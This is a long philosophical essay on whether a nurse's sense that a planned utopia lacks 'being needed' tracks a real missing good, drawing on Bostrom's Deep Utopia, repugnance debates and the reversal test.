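If putting a feature back would end the complaint, that is a reason to think the complaint was about that feature. Callard imagines the planners of Chautauqua apologizing to James for forgetting struggle and arranging for everyone to spend an hour a day climbing out of a pit. She doesn't think he would be satisfied, partly because struggle that planners provide on purpose would feel fake.

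If she is right, "struggle" may be the wrong name for what James missed. Or the name may be right, but an hour in a pit may not be the kind of struggle he had in mind. Hanson suggests that people want to get good things by struggling, rather than wanting good things and struggle separately, and the pit doesn't let them do that. James's final view also implies that the pit would fail, since nobody in it is pursuing an ideal.

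A failed attempt to restore what is missing can therefore lead to a more exact name for it. But someone attached to a name can always say afterwards that the planners restored the wrong thing. Ruth can guard against this by saying beforehand what would count as restoring what she would miss.

Hidden motives make the results harder to interpret. Callard points out that someone who secretly wants a thing should be happier when she gets it, whether or not she knows she wanted it. Hanson replies that people may like complaining, and would complain loudly even in the world that suited them best. They may also want their motives to stay hidden, in which case a planner would spoil the satisfaction by openly catering to them. With these additions, Hanson's theory fits whether a person stops complaining or continues, so the restoration test can't provide evidence against it.

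Success would be ambiguous too. If James stopped complaining after the planners added a dangerous climb, he might have wanted danger or just grown tired of lectures. The planners would have to wait until the climb was no longer new and see whether he was still content.

They could also check the name by imagining a world with much more of the feature it describes. If struggle is what comfortable lives lack, then people who barely survive have plenty of it. Hanson suggests that a large population of such people might be better than a smaller, rich one, if the poor found a great deal of meaning in their small victories. Callard finds that world as repugnant as the utopia, and sees no reason to trust her repugnance in one case and ignore it in the other. Her reaction suggests that "struggle" is too broad a name for whatever James missed, although struggle could still have some value that misery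 outweighs.

### Reactions that resist words

Ruth may try all these methods and still be unable to say what is wrong. She could then point out that the commissioners rely on feelings too. James argues in *On a Certain Blindness in Human Beings* that all judgments of worth depend on the feelings that things arouse in us, and that people without feelings could not judge any situation to be more valuable than another. If he is right, the commissioners can't dismiss Ruth's unease merely because it is a feeling.

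Unease is evidence that a good is missing only if people are more likely to feel it when a good is missing than when nothing is. Suppose the commissioners first think there is a 50% chance that they forgot something important. They estimate that 90% of people like Ruth would feel uneasy if they had forgotten something, and that 60% would feel uneasy even if they had forgotten nothing, because the future is so strange. Her unease should then raise their estimate from 50% to 60%. If 90% would feel uneasy either way, it should not change their estimate. Her inability to explain the feeling matters only if unexplained feelings are a worse guide to missing goods than explained ones.

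Kass denies that they are worse in the cases that matter most. He thinks nobody can give an argument fully adequate to the horror of incest, cannibalism or the mutilation of a corpse, and that this does not make the horror suspect. We are more inclined to distrust someone who tries to explain the wrongness of incest by the genetic risks of inbreeding alone. Kass concludes that widespread revulsion is prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning that it counts until those who call it timidity or superstition give a good reason to set it aside. He also thinks that people can put part of the wisdom of their horror into words, and he objects that cloning would confuse a child's identity, turn procreation into manufacture and give parents despotic control over their children.

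His examples don't suit his purpose well. He includes murder and rape, but anyone can say a good deal about why those are wrong, starting with the harm to the victim. Nearly everyone already condemns the other acts on his list too, so they cannot show that revulsion is reliable when people disagree, as they do about cloning.

Roache and Clarke, in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance*, reply that intuitions are often reliable but can mislead people in circumstances unlike those in which they evolved. They explain the intuition against incest as a way to prevent inbreeding, and note that people still have it when no child could result. Kass is suspicious of this sort of explanation, and he has a point, since the origin of a feeling doesn't settle whether the act is wrong. Incest might also damage the trust families depend on.

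Their list of warning signs is more useful. They advise caution about an intuition that is inconsistent, at odds with a person's deeper beliefs, hard to articulate or defend, or about a situation far from everyday life. Ruth's unease has at least the last two features. They add that people judge an outcome more likely when examples of it come easily to mind, and that far more people know *Brave New World* than any happy story about human enhancement. They recommend "wisdom in reflecting on repugnance" in place of Kass's wisdom of repugnance. They would still use intuitions, but would test them against a person's other beliefs and revise whichever hold up worst.

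According to The Aquila Report's *The Meaning of the Gosnell Trial*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote in 2004 that people have used repugnance as a powerful weapon to exclude certain groups. Kass answers that he never claimed repugnance was always right, and he gives the old repugnance at interracial marriage as an example of mere prejudice. But he thinks nobody would want to live in a society without guilt, shame or indignation. This is a reasonable defense of having such feelings, but it gives people no way to tell wise repugnance from prejudice.

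May (2016), in *Repugnance as Performance Error*, argues that disgust is psychologically irrelevant because it does not influence moral judgment in the way both sides assume. If so, people who recoil from cloning may already have judged it wrong on other grounds, to which their disgust adds nothing.

*Reasons reflection and repugnance* offers a way to tell which intuitions are reliable. Wise people rely on an intuition only when they have developed it through reflection, training and experience, and they remain ready to reflect on it again. Ruth has had people depend on her for decades, so she deserves some trust when she says that this matters to her. She deserves less trust when she says that nothing in a world without illness could take its place, because she has never experienced such a world. James has a weaker case than Ruth, because he had spent only a week at Chautauqua and, after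 a few hours on a train, no longer believed his own first account of what was wrong with it.

Kass's rule about the burden of argument does not help James much either. It applies to widespread revulsion, and thousands of people at Chautauqua seem to have enjoyed themselves.

### How finding words can change a value

Finding a word for what Ruth values may also change what she values. In his essay "What Is Human Agency?", the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues that people often do not have a fixed value waiting to be named. When they put into words a confused sense of what matters to them, the words shape what they notice, and so what they go on to care about. He still thinks that people can describe what matters to them in ways that distort it, and can later find a more faithful description.

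If Ruth says she would miss being needed, she will probably think of patients who had nobody else. If she says she would miss being good at something hard, she will think of difficult wounds that she dressed well. Both descriptions may be true, but a challenging hobby might satisfy the second wish and would not satisfy the first. Her choice of words could therefore change which futures she is willing to accept. Taylor's view fits well with Callard's suggestion that people have not finished working out what they want. It fits less well with Hanson's view that the want was there all along and that describing it correctly would not change it.

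The commissioners could easily influence the answer. If they hand Ruth a list of possible losses and she picks "purpose", she may come to care about purpose because they gave her the word. They would do better to let her try her own words first, and to ask other people separately whether they would miss anything. If several people independently gave similar descriptions, the commissioners would have less reason to think they had planted the idea. They could also ask Ruth again a month later, in case she had thought of a better description.

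Putting a value into words can also weaken it. Roache and Clarke quote the conservative writer Yuval Levin, who says that a moral taboo loses its authority once people argue for and against it in public. A woman who explains in detail why she would never sell her grandmother's ring has already begun to treat selling it as an option. Levin still thinks that conservatives who want to influence policy in a democracy have to make their case openly. Ruth is in the same position, because the commission will have nothing specific to consider if she says only that something is missing.

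Suppose she decides that what is missing is being needed by people who would be worse off without her. She has compared this with being busy, being thanked and being skilled, and it comes closest to what troubled her when she first read the description. She may still be wrong, but the commissioners now have something definite they could try to add to their future.

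## Whether a missing good can be restored by design

Ruth has told the commissioners that she would miss being needed by people who would be worse off without her. They could try to restore that good in their future. If they can't, they could offer her something similar, or enough of other goods that she would still be better off overall. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a harder version of this problem, because people in the future he imagines have even less that they need to do.

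### No jobs, and then no needs

Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligent machines safely and use them well. They then live in a post-instrumental world, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, and they can reshape human nature as they like. He calls this a "solved world" and asks what would give life meaning there.

Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* under the same title, explains that Bostrom separates two problems. Shallow redundancy arises when machines do almost all paid work. Bostrom considers this relatively superficial and thinks people could deal with it by building a culture that teaches them to enjoy leisure through art, sport, nature, food and conversation. He gives historical examples of such a culture. Deep redundancy arises when effort outside work also loses its practical point. Nobody has to exercise if tiny machines can condition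 the body during sleep, or study if an AI can edit new knowledge and skills into the brain.

The commission's future has only shallow redundancy. Someone there who wants to play the cello still has to practice, whereas in Bostrom's future she could wake up able to play.

People in a solved world would still have wants that nobody could satisfy. In *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)*, a 2024 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom mentions two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. But such wants would bring back few human jobs, because machines would do almost any job better and more cheaply.

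Ruth may think this future too far-fetched to consider. According to Hammerton, Bostrom answers that extreme conditions can reveal what human values consist of, much as a particle accelerator reveals what matter consists of. If we imagine a future without practical needs, we can ask which activities people would still value.

### Goods that depend on being needed

Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that practical needs shape a human life as an exoskeleton shapes an insect. People have to pay the rent and brush their teeth. Many take pride in supporting a family or contributing to society, and even someone who does neither may be trying to get fit or improve her home. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, another review of the book, reports his finding that many activities people call intrinsically valuable owe a large part of their value to being useful, and lose much of their appeal when a person's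 effort no longer helps.

| Activity | What ends the practical need | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Earning a living | Machines produce everything more cheaply | Company and routine, if people arrange them |
| Exercising | Machines keep the body fit | Enjoyment of a run |
| Studying | Brain editing supplies the knowledge | The pleasure of working something out |
| Making discoveries | Machines get there first | Understanding what they found |
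| Nursing | Nobody is ill | Very little |
| Listening to a friend's troubles | A machine listens better | The friend's wish to talk to this person |
| Raising children | A machine is more skilled and patient | Love, and the child's wish for this parent |

The hardest suggestion to accept is Bostrom's, quoted in The Independent, that parents might be "slightly harming" a child whenever they did the parenting themselves in a world where machines did it better. The philosopher Harvey Lederman explains the reasoning in his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*. A parent who sometimes snaps at a child, when a machine never would, is being selfish by getting in the machine's way. Lederman is not sure that Bostrom is right. Many acts of care meet only small needs, and the value of people helping each other may outweigh the benefit of having a machine do it better. For example, a child may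 well prefer her father's clumsy reading of a bedtime story to a perfect one.

People often care who helps them as well as how good the help is. Friends and parents could therefore remain useful for longer than nurses, because a patient with an infected leg mostly wants somebody competent.

### Pleasure, beauty and golf

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander reads Bostrom's replies as answers to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Someone who doesn't mind how happiness comes about can just have pleasure. Others want to earn it, and the most demanding want to make a difference to somebody else.

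Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that getting rid of suffering might be reason enough to want a solved world, but he sets this aside to ask what positive goods it could contain, beginning with pleasure. He thinks pleasure may be the most important one, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they sampled what advanced technology could provide. But a treatment that produced so much pleasure could also make them approve of almost anything.

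Alexander points out that technology could also produce feelings of meaning. Ruth could wake every morning with a strong sense that people depended on her. That would be enough if she valued only the feeling. But she said she would miss being needed, and the feeling would not make anyone need her.

Besides pleasure, Bostrom's future includes what he calls experience texture, meaning that people would enjoy contemplating beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness. He notes that some traditional ideas of heaven are like this. Moore complained that a heaven of pure contemplation left out friendship, but Bostrom can include friends in his future. By Moore's standards, that future would already contain the most valuable things we know.

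Alexander wonders whether people who live for a billion years would run out of art to appreciate. Bostrom is unsure, but suggests that they could learn to care about finer and finer differences. He also points out that some pleasures don't wear out in this way. A cup of tea may be as good on someone's 200th birthday as it was a century earlier.

People can enjoy drinking tea or walking the dog without achieving anything. Other activities need a goal. Bostrom's example is golf. Nobody needs the ball to be in the hole, but a player who adopts that goal has something to strive for. She must also accept a limit on how she reaches it, since she could otherwise carry the ball there by hand. People in utopia would likewise have to make doing without the machines' help part of their goals. Bostrom calls this artificial purpose.

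Lederman finds the same idea in the philosopher Bernard Suits, who argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that games could give people a sense of purpose in a post-instrumental world. Suits defined games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Lederman prefers to call them artificial projects, because the definition also covers the race to the South Pole. Such projects can be real achievements by Bradford's definition.

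Alexander doubts that sport would survive so easily. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from a person's genes and training exactly how much she would lift in two years, there would be little reason to watch. If athletes could buy robot bodies, the richest would win. Competitors could agree to ban both, but he thinks most of the talent would then go into arguing about the rules. Chess gives some reason for optimism. Lederman observes that it has never been more popular, more than twenty years after a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. One of his readers replied that computers have made the world championship less interesting, because so much now depends on technical preparation. Both may be right, since most people who enjoy chess are not competing for the championship.

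### Struggle that planners supply

Callard's example of a daily hour in a pit suggested that James would not have liked Chautauqua any better with struggle added. On Minds Almost Meeting, she also considers a version in which the struggle leads to something people want. They can go boating, but only after waiting in a long line. She thinks it would undermine people's satisfaction to know that the planners had set up the line to make boating feel earned.

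Hanson agrees, because he thinks people's effort has to cause the good they get. Here, effort causes the good only because the planners first made boats harder to get. One group works to prevent what another works to achieve, and everyone knows they could all have gone boating straight away.

Callard thinks people like to achieve things by struggling but mind when someone caters to that motive, because a world that caters to it stops feeling real. She compares their reaction to that of children who distrust their parents' praise and get angry when they find out that a lucky event was planned. She doesn't think the trouble is that planners expose the motive, and she expects that nobody would mind much if billboards everywhere announced it.

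Hanson's counterexample is that in standard Christian theology, God filled the world with obstacles to achieve his own ends, and believers accept this. If so, knowing that someone designed a struggle does not always make it seem fake. Callard, who says she is not a Christian, suggests that believers accept God's obstacles because they regard God as inscrutable. Hanson adds that people do not expect to choose or construct what they hold sacred. Another, simpler difference may be that believers usually think God's obstacles serve some purpose beyond keeping people occupied. An apprentice will put up with tedious exercises if she thinks they will make her a better carpenter, but she might well stop if she learned that her teacher only wanted to keep her busy.

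Games are a problem for Callard's objection. Golfers know that somebody designed the course to be difficult. The teacher James Naismith invented basketball in 1891 to occupy a restless gym class, and that origin doesn't make the game seem fake to players. Golf also meets Hanson's condition about effort, because a golfer can score 80 only by playing the strokes, even if a machine could put the ball in the hole. A boat trip, by contrast, is the same trip whether or not the passengers waited for it.

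But golfers don't have to believe that anyone needs the ball in the hole. Ruth wants people to need her, and planners who arranged patients for her would give her the appearance of what she wants. The objection is therefore much stronger against artificial patients than against golf.

Planners could try to hide the arrangement. Hanson suspects that people already do something similar when they spend more years at school than they need and pretend that the extra years are necessary. Alexander imagines going further, with people forgetting that they live in utopia and spending a century as Napoleon. Ruth could also forget, and work in a simulated hospital where her work would feel real. But if the simulated patients feel nothing, she is not helping anyone, and if they do feel pain, the planners have made people ill to give her something to do.

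People can also make a struggle real by giving up their own way out. Bostrom suggests this almost in passing, and Alexander likes it more than anything else in the book. There could be zones without rescue machines, where a climber who falls into a crevasse dies. Alexander asks what should happen if she changes her mind as she lies there, and whether the law should allow a zone with no safe word. He also imagines a farming village whose people go hungry if the corn doesn't grow.

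A zone like this might restore what Ruth would miss. Climbers on an expedition choose a danger they could avoid, but one who breaks a leg really needs the expedition's doctor. The doctor has no reason to feel that planners are catering to her, because the climbers came for the mountain. If they had gone without rescue machines so that she would have patients, she would be in much the same position as someone waiting in line for a boat.

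Restoring the good this way means people get hurt. Adults may accept that risk for themselves, but children born in the farming village would not have chosen to go hungry. Ruth would also depend on other people continuing to refuse better care, and she could not honestly hope they would refuse it for her sake.

### Needs that people create for each other

Someone who makes a promise creates a real reason to act. If Ruth promises to visit a retired colleague on Tuesday, he will expect her, and he may feel let down if she sends a machine instead, even one that is better company than she is.

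Bostrom described a similar case to Clearer Thinking. If Ruth cares about satisfying her colleague's wishes, and he wishes her to do a certain thing herself, she can satisfy him only by doing it. Bostrom admits that the bare example is "a bit hokey", and Alexander's version is even stranger. One person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and alters his own brain if necessary to keep the pledge, so the climber has someone to save from sadness. Alexander calls this gimmicky and suggests that playing in a competition that one's community cares about would be more natural.

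Callard's objection has more to do with why people set up a need than with whether they set it up. Football supporters are sad when their team loses, but they did not become supporters to give the players something to do. Motive matters for promises too. If Ruth's colleague asked for the visit because he enjoys her company, she has a real purpose. If he asked because a counselor told him she needed one, she would probably feel patronized when she found out, although he would still be waiting for her on Tuesday.

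Bostrom thinks shared traditions can provide purposes of this kind on a larger scale. A community that built robots to perform its rituals would not have continued the tradition. Alexander gives the example of a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, which only they can do. He doubts religion would be as secure. If people became intelligent enough to work out which religion was true, going to church might feel like paying taxes. It is also hard to see what they would pray for if they had no unmet needs.

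Most of the purposes Bostrom expects to survive come from other people and their shared communities and traditions. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a blog review of Bostrom's book, also describes social interaction as the subject of much of it. But machines may compete with people as companions too. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, has a friend who still prefers him to an AI for discussing her problems, but she has other friends whom she doesn't prefer to the AI. Most people would think it bad for AI to replace human company. Bostrom wonders whether a generation that grew up with AI companions would regard that view as merely their elders' hang-up.

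The commission's future keeps friendship, so Ruth could ask whether she has named her loss correctly. Her friends there would miss her, so they would be worse off without her. If that doesn't satisfy her, then "being needed by people who would be worse off without her" is too broad a description. Perhaps she would miss being useful to strangers who need a nurse but have no particular reason to want Ruth. The mountain expedition supplies this, but promises and traditions don't easily do so, because they depend on people wanting a particular person to act.

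### Quiet values

On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom compares what he calls quiet values to stars, which people can't see during the day because the sun is so much brighter. His examples include honoring ancestors, continuing a tradition and giving one's life a beautiful shape. Urgent needs now keep people from noticing these values, and it makes sense to attend first to pain and injustice. If those were gone, people could become more sensitive to quieter reasons for acting, as their pupils widen in the dark, and he thinks they would be right to give those reasons more weight.

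Many of these reasons are aesthetic in a broad sense. Bostrom suggests that lives could become more like works of art, whose significance often depends on who made them, why and how. A machine could write a better speech for a friend's wedding, but a guest who reads it out has not done what the couple asked.

If there are many such values, the commission's list may have left out goods that its own future would contain. Bostrom suspects that the future contains a good missing from the list, much as Ruth suspects that the present does. The commissioners can't dismiss her suspicion as vague and then rely on his.

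Quiet values may still not make up for what people lose. Suppose that tending a grandmother's grave is worth 2 and saving a patient is worth 100. When nobody is ill, tending the grave may be the best thing left to do, and it deserves more attention than before. But it is still worth 2, just as a star gives off no more light at night than during the day. To replace the lost 100, quiet values would have to be very numerous, or worth much more than people now think. Bostrom believes that there are many of them and that they might be really important. But he has only a few examples to support this, since he also believes that they are mostly obscure to us now.

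Bostrom's examples may also reflect his own surroundings. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that Bostrom asks what would satisfy people like himself, academics in rich Western societies. He argues that people elsewhere or in the past would find much less in the book about how to satisfy their desires, and notes that it contains little about honor or having countless descendants. In some societies, honoring ancestors is among people's most pressing duties rather than a quiet value.

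### Meaning without making a difference

Some people will feel that all this misses the point, because nothing important depends on what they do. Hammerton explains that Bostrom addresses this complaint using the work of Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher of meaning in life. On Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. Bostrom acknowledges that people in a deep utopia would not meet this condition if their efforts were entirely redundant.

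He answers that they could direct their lives towards the good in another way, by being virtuous people who love and appreciate the good things around them. They would have better opportunities for this than anyone has now. He then asks why that isn't enough, and develops his own theory, which he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". On this theory, a life can be meaningful without producing anything good.

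Suppose a child recovers from pneumonia. The nurse who looked after her and a stranger who reads about it in the newspaper both love the good that has happened. But many people would say that the night the nurse spent at the bedside adds meaning to her life that the stranger's pleasure does not add to his. Bostrom can accept this and still hold that a life can be meaningful without producing value. But then people in deep utopia would still lack the kind of meaning that Ruth has now.

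Bostrom could respond that people in utopia have so much else. Hammerton's main criticism is that suggesting rich experiences may compensate for a lack of meaning is different from defending an account of how different sources of value weigh against each other in a life. Bostrom does only the first. Without such an account, which would need rules for combining goods, nobody can tell whether the compensation is large enough. Hammerton also notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. He allows that Bostrom might reply that he did not set out to settle technical questions in value theory.

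Bayesian Investor thinks Bostrom neglects a better answer, mentioning only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. The reviewer also expects his own feelings about purpose to change a great deal over a life of millions of years. If purpose is valuable only because people want it, people who stopped wanting it would lose nothing by not having it. People who could redesign human nature could remove that desire very quickly. But if being useful has final value, someone who no longer cared about it would still be missing a good, and would be less likely to notice.

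### Discovery, service and retirement

Lederman tries to say which losses would be real. As a child he learned to think of discoveries as among the great prizes of life, and he fears a world in which machines make them all. But he now thinks discoveries matter for what they bring about. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life any worse, because he was the one who relieved human suffering.

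This shows that being first has little value in itself, which is less than Lederman concludes. Fleming still found penicillin without being told about it, and that could be valuable even if someone else had found it earlier. If it is, people in a solved world could have this good by trying to prove theorems without looking up the machines' proofs. Lederman admits that a future in which he learned what machines had already found would not console him much, since he was trained to produce knowledge.

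He thinks service is different, because working to meet other people's needs is good in itself and its end would be a real loss. But he denies that the world would be worse overall. He argues that most work is bad, citing Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan whose popular 2021 post praised "lying flat", or giving up the struggle to get ahead. He thinks love, friendship and new works of art would more than make up for the loss of work. He also finds it strangely narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because it takes away one's chance to be a hero.

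That criticism would be unfair to Ruth. She can want her patients to be well and still notice that she will lose something when they are. Lederman seems to agree, because he says people can reasonably grieve for something even when its loss is better on balance. But his confidence that the other goods would more than compensate faces the same difficulty as Bostrom's. He names goods that he thinks are more important than work but does not explain how to compare them with it.

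His readers disagreed about whether chosen projects would be enough. One wrote that most people cannot find real meaning without objectives that go beyond games. Another, who had been retired for more than four years, was happy spending the time on films, books and video games and did not look for meaning. Lederman thinks academics may find it harder than other people to be satisfied with hobbies, because they love their jobs. A few blog comments are weak evidence, and retired people are an imperfect test because many still have families who rely on them.

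*Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) describes several ways in which automation could remove meaning from work. Some philosophers worry about an achievement gap, when a person no longer plays a crucial part in producing a valuable outcome. Others add a striving gap, because people may lose the effort as well as the result, and still others think people lose many other kinds of meaning when a machine takes over a task. Artificial purpose could fill the striving gap fairly well, since a difficult climb takes as much effort as a difficult shift on a ward. It does less to fill the achievement gap if the outcome has to be valuable, as it was for Ruth's patients.

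Scripter disagrees with people who say that anyone who loses a job can find meaning elsewhere, perhaps in something better. He accepts that work is not the only source of meaning, but argues that much of the meaning in people's lives comes from relationships and projects they have built up over many years, which a new activity cannot simply replace. A society that treats paid work as proof of a person's worth makes the loss harder still. If Ruth lost her job at fifty-five, she could join a choir the next week, but she would not have thirty years of singing behind her, and her neighbors might still think of her as unemployed.

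He limits this argument to the period when machines are replacing workers but society still revolves around work. It may not apply to people born long after the last jobs have gone, who could build their lives around other things. The commission describes life two centuries from now, so it covers only such people. It leaves out the nurses who lose their jobs during the transition, and artificial purposes that suit their descendants may be of little use to them.

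## Testing whether a sense of loss is only attachment to the familiar

If the commissioners can't restore what Ruth would miss, they may doubt that she would lose anything of value. She has been a nurse for decades, and people often miss what they are used to, whether or not it was good. Nobody born into the commission's future will be used to nursing the sick. If Ruth's sense of loss is only attachment to a familiar life, those people will not share it, and the commission has no reason to add "being needed" to its list.

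### Keeping what one has

An experiment with electricity customers in California shows how strongly people can prefer an option they already have. Some customers had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price, one of which was labeled as their existing service. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep their service, and 5.8% chose the reliable service that the first group had.

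Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite this result as evidence of status quo bias. If the customers had judged the options on their merits, similar shares of both groups should have picked the reliable service, unless the groups had very different needs. Many other studies have found evidence of the same bias, though no single study proves that people are being irrational. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, found that people in experiments stuck disproportionately with existing options, as did faculty members choosing health and retirement plans. A later replication, *Revisiting status quo bias*, used two samples of just over 300 Americans and found the effect in three of four decisions.

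Preferring what one has is not always a mistake. In another experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a bar of chocolate, then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord point out that the students may have become attached to their gifts, which need not be irrational, but becoming attached to a mug doesn't make it a better mug. Ruth's grief for her work could likewise be reasonable even if she is wrong to conclude that a world without nurses is worse.

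### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to tell whether people who oppose a change have this bias. Their main example is a safe and affordable way to make people more intelligent. Many people think the results would be bad on balance, and most of them would presumably also think it bad to make everyone less intelligent. Anyone who holds both views is committed to thinking that present intelligence is at a local optimum, meaning that a small move in either direction would make things worse.

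The reversal test begins with someone who thinks it would be bad to change some quantity in one direction. We ask her about changing it in the opposite direction. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level can't be improved. If she has no good explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test uses an argument about probability. Suppose there are a hundred possible levels of intelligence, and only two are local optima. Unless something has pushed people towards either optimum, the chance that the present level is one of them is 2%.

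Some critics of enhancement do not need to explain why the present level is best, because they do not reject both an increase and a decrease. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects that genetic enhancement would give parents more control over what their children are like, but he also seems to think that parents already have too much. Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass the reversal test.

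### Four ways to defend the present level

People who reject change in both directions can sometimes defend their position, for example by appealing to evolution. The average ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to the best available, because people with a much worse ratio would have left fewer descendants. But natural selection favors reproduction, which is not the same as a good life, and human circumstances have changed. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce but harms many people today. A bigger brain also uses more energy, which mattered much more when people often went hungry. Bostrom and Ord conclude that this defense works for heart size but not for intelligence.

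The expense and disruption of a change can also outweigh its benefits. Few people doubt that metric units are better than American ones, but the United States might still be right to keep its own. Someone can therefore oppose a change without claiming that the present arrangement is best. Making children more intelligent might require schools to rewrite their curricula. Bostrom and Ord reply that schools often do this anyway, and that society would go through the transition once but keep the benefits permanently.

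Risk justifies leaving things alone if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, but uncertainty alone does not, since the results may be better than anyone expects. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry, music or humor, and Bostrom and Ord think this makes uncertainty a strong reason for enhancement. But the tribe could not have foreseen nuclear weapons either, so the example mainly shows that unforeseen results can be good or bad.

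The last defence is that we owe moral duties only to particular people, those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. On this view, nobody has a duty to create new people with better lives, and a very large change to an existing person might amount to replacing her. Bostrom and Ord answer that children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. Existing people would also benefit from more capable doctors and carers when they are old. Ruth could use this defence, since nobody in the commission's future has been born yet, but it would show only that she has no duty to bring that future about, not that the future lacks something of value.

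### The poisoned water supply

Judging whether the drawbacks of a change outweigh its benefits takes intuition, which may itself be biased. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a double reversal test, which they explain with a story.

In one thought experiment, a chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to cancel the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and everyone will slowly become more intelligent than before the accident. Should people put poison in the water to stop this?

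In an example with invented numbers, a poison in the water would cut intelligence from 100 to 95, but a therapy keeps it at 100. When the poison goes, intelligence rises to 105. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to prevent that rise. If preventing it would be wrong, then 105 seems better than 100, and people with clean water have a strong reason to take the therapy and go straight to 105.

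In the story, "status quo" can mean either the present level of intelligence or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The two usually coincide, but when the poison disappears, people have to choose between them. Anyone who decides against adding poison has already weighed the costs and risks of being more intelligent, so she can't raise them again as a separate objection.

She could object that the cases differ in other ways. By the time the poison disappears, people have had years to get used to the therapy, and taking it when the water is clean might set a precedent for further enhancement. Bostrom and Ord doubt that getting used to it would matter much. They answer the worry about precedent by imagining a series of such accidents, each of which leaves people more intelligent than before, and asking at which point anyone should have refused the therapy or kept the poison.

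A more serious difficulty is that people may refuse to add the poison because they think it wrong to poison anyone, whatever the results. We could then learn little from their answer about whether 105 is better than 100. Bostrom and Ord allow for such moral differences and say their argument is only about consequences.

### Longer lives

The healthy human lifespan suits the test because it is a single quantity that can go up or down. In *Beyond Therapy*, the President's Council on Bioethics expressed many doubts about using medicine to lengthen the lifespan. The council wondered whether people should undo some of the past century's gains if too long a life has less worth. It said that it would not favor this, and that it did not regard the present average lifespan as ideal.

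Bostrom and Ord think the council stopped too soon. If both longer and shorter lives would be worse, the council needs to explain why it thinks the present length is about right. If the present length is not right, making lives either longer or shorter should be an improvement.

The four defences support the council only in part. The argument from evolution is weak, since natural selection has no general tendency to produce the lifespan that is best for people. Longer lives would disrupt pensions and careers, but mostly during the transition. Risk is a better argument, because a society in which powerful people never retire might stop changing. Duties to particular people count against the council, since longer lives would benefit people who are already alive.

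In the double reversal test, an environmental factor threatens to shorten healthy lives, and doctors prevent this by slowing aging. Later the factor is about to disappear, so people will live longer than before. Almost nobody would take up heavy smoking to keep lifespans as they were. This is good evidence that a somewhat longer healthy life would be better, but it is little evidence about whether a life of a thousand years would be.

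Bostrom and Ord don't think the tests favor every change. If everyone became four inches taller, people would need new clothes, vehicles and doorways and would gain nothing obvious. If people were taking growth hormone to avoid becoming shorter, and the cause of the height loss disappeared, they might sensibly stop.

### A utopia has no single opposite

Ruth's case is harder to test than the lifespan case because the commission's future changes many things at once. To reverse those changes, the commissioners would have to describe a world with more disease, more poverty and more necessary work. Ruth would reject that world too, but this doesn't show bias, because she can say that it is worse because more people are ill and that the commission's future is worse because nobody is needed.

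The commissioners could instead reverse one change at a time. Ruth would welcome less disease and less poverty, so she shows no attachment to the present amounts of either. They could then ask whether she wants people to have to work more than they do now. If she says no, she seems to claim that the present amount is exactly right. But she might hold a view like the one in this table, whose numbers are invented.

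| Weekly hours of work that others need | Value of the whole life |
|---|---|
| 60 | 40 |
| 40 (the present) | 60 |
| 20 | 75 |
| 0 | 50 |

Ruth would oppose longer hours, welcome a cut to twenty, and oppose having no necessary work. She passes the reversal test because she doesn't think the present is best, but she can still reject the commission's plan. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. A large change spans a wider range of levels than a small one, so it is more likely to overshoot the best level.

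Other parts of a utopia have no obvious opposite. People can have more or fewer hours of work, but it is unclear what would reverse a change from helping patients to playing golf. Bostrom and Ord designed their test for continuous quantities. Testing each change separately can also miss their combined effect. The village, for example, would keep its habit of mutual help if it lost any four of its five hardships, but not if it lost all five.

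Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognize. He also thinks that they need to modify the test and clarify the burden of proof it creates, and that they overlooked a way to meet this burden. Bostrom and Ord had already said that defenders of the present could often answer the challenge. They ask for a reason, and Ruth has at least begun to give one by saying that she would miss being needed.

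### Nozick's experience machine

Since the whole package has no clear opposite, it may be better to isolate the good that is in doubt. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, does this by removing one thing and keeping everything else that might matter. He imagines a machine that can give a person any experience she wants by stimulating her brain. She will think she is writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Other people can plug in too, so she doesn't have to stay out to look after them. Nozick asks whether she would plug in for life.

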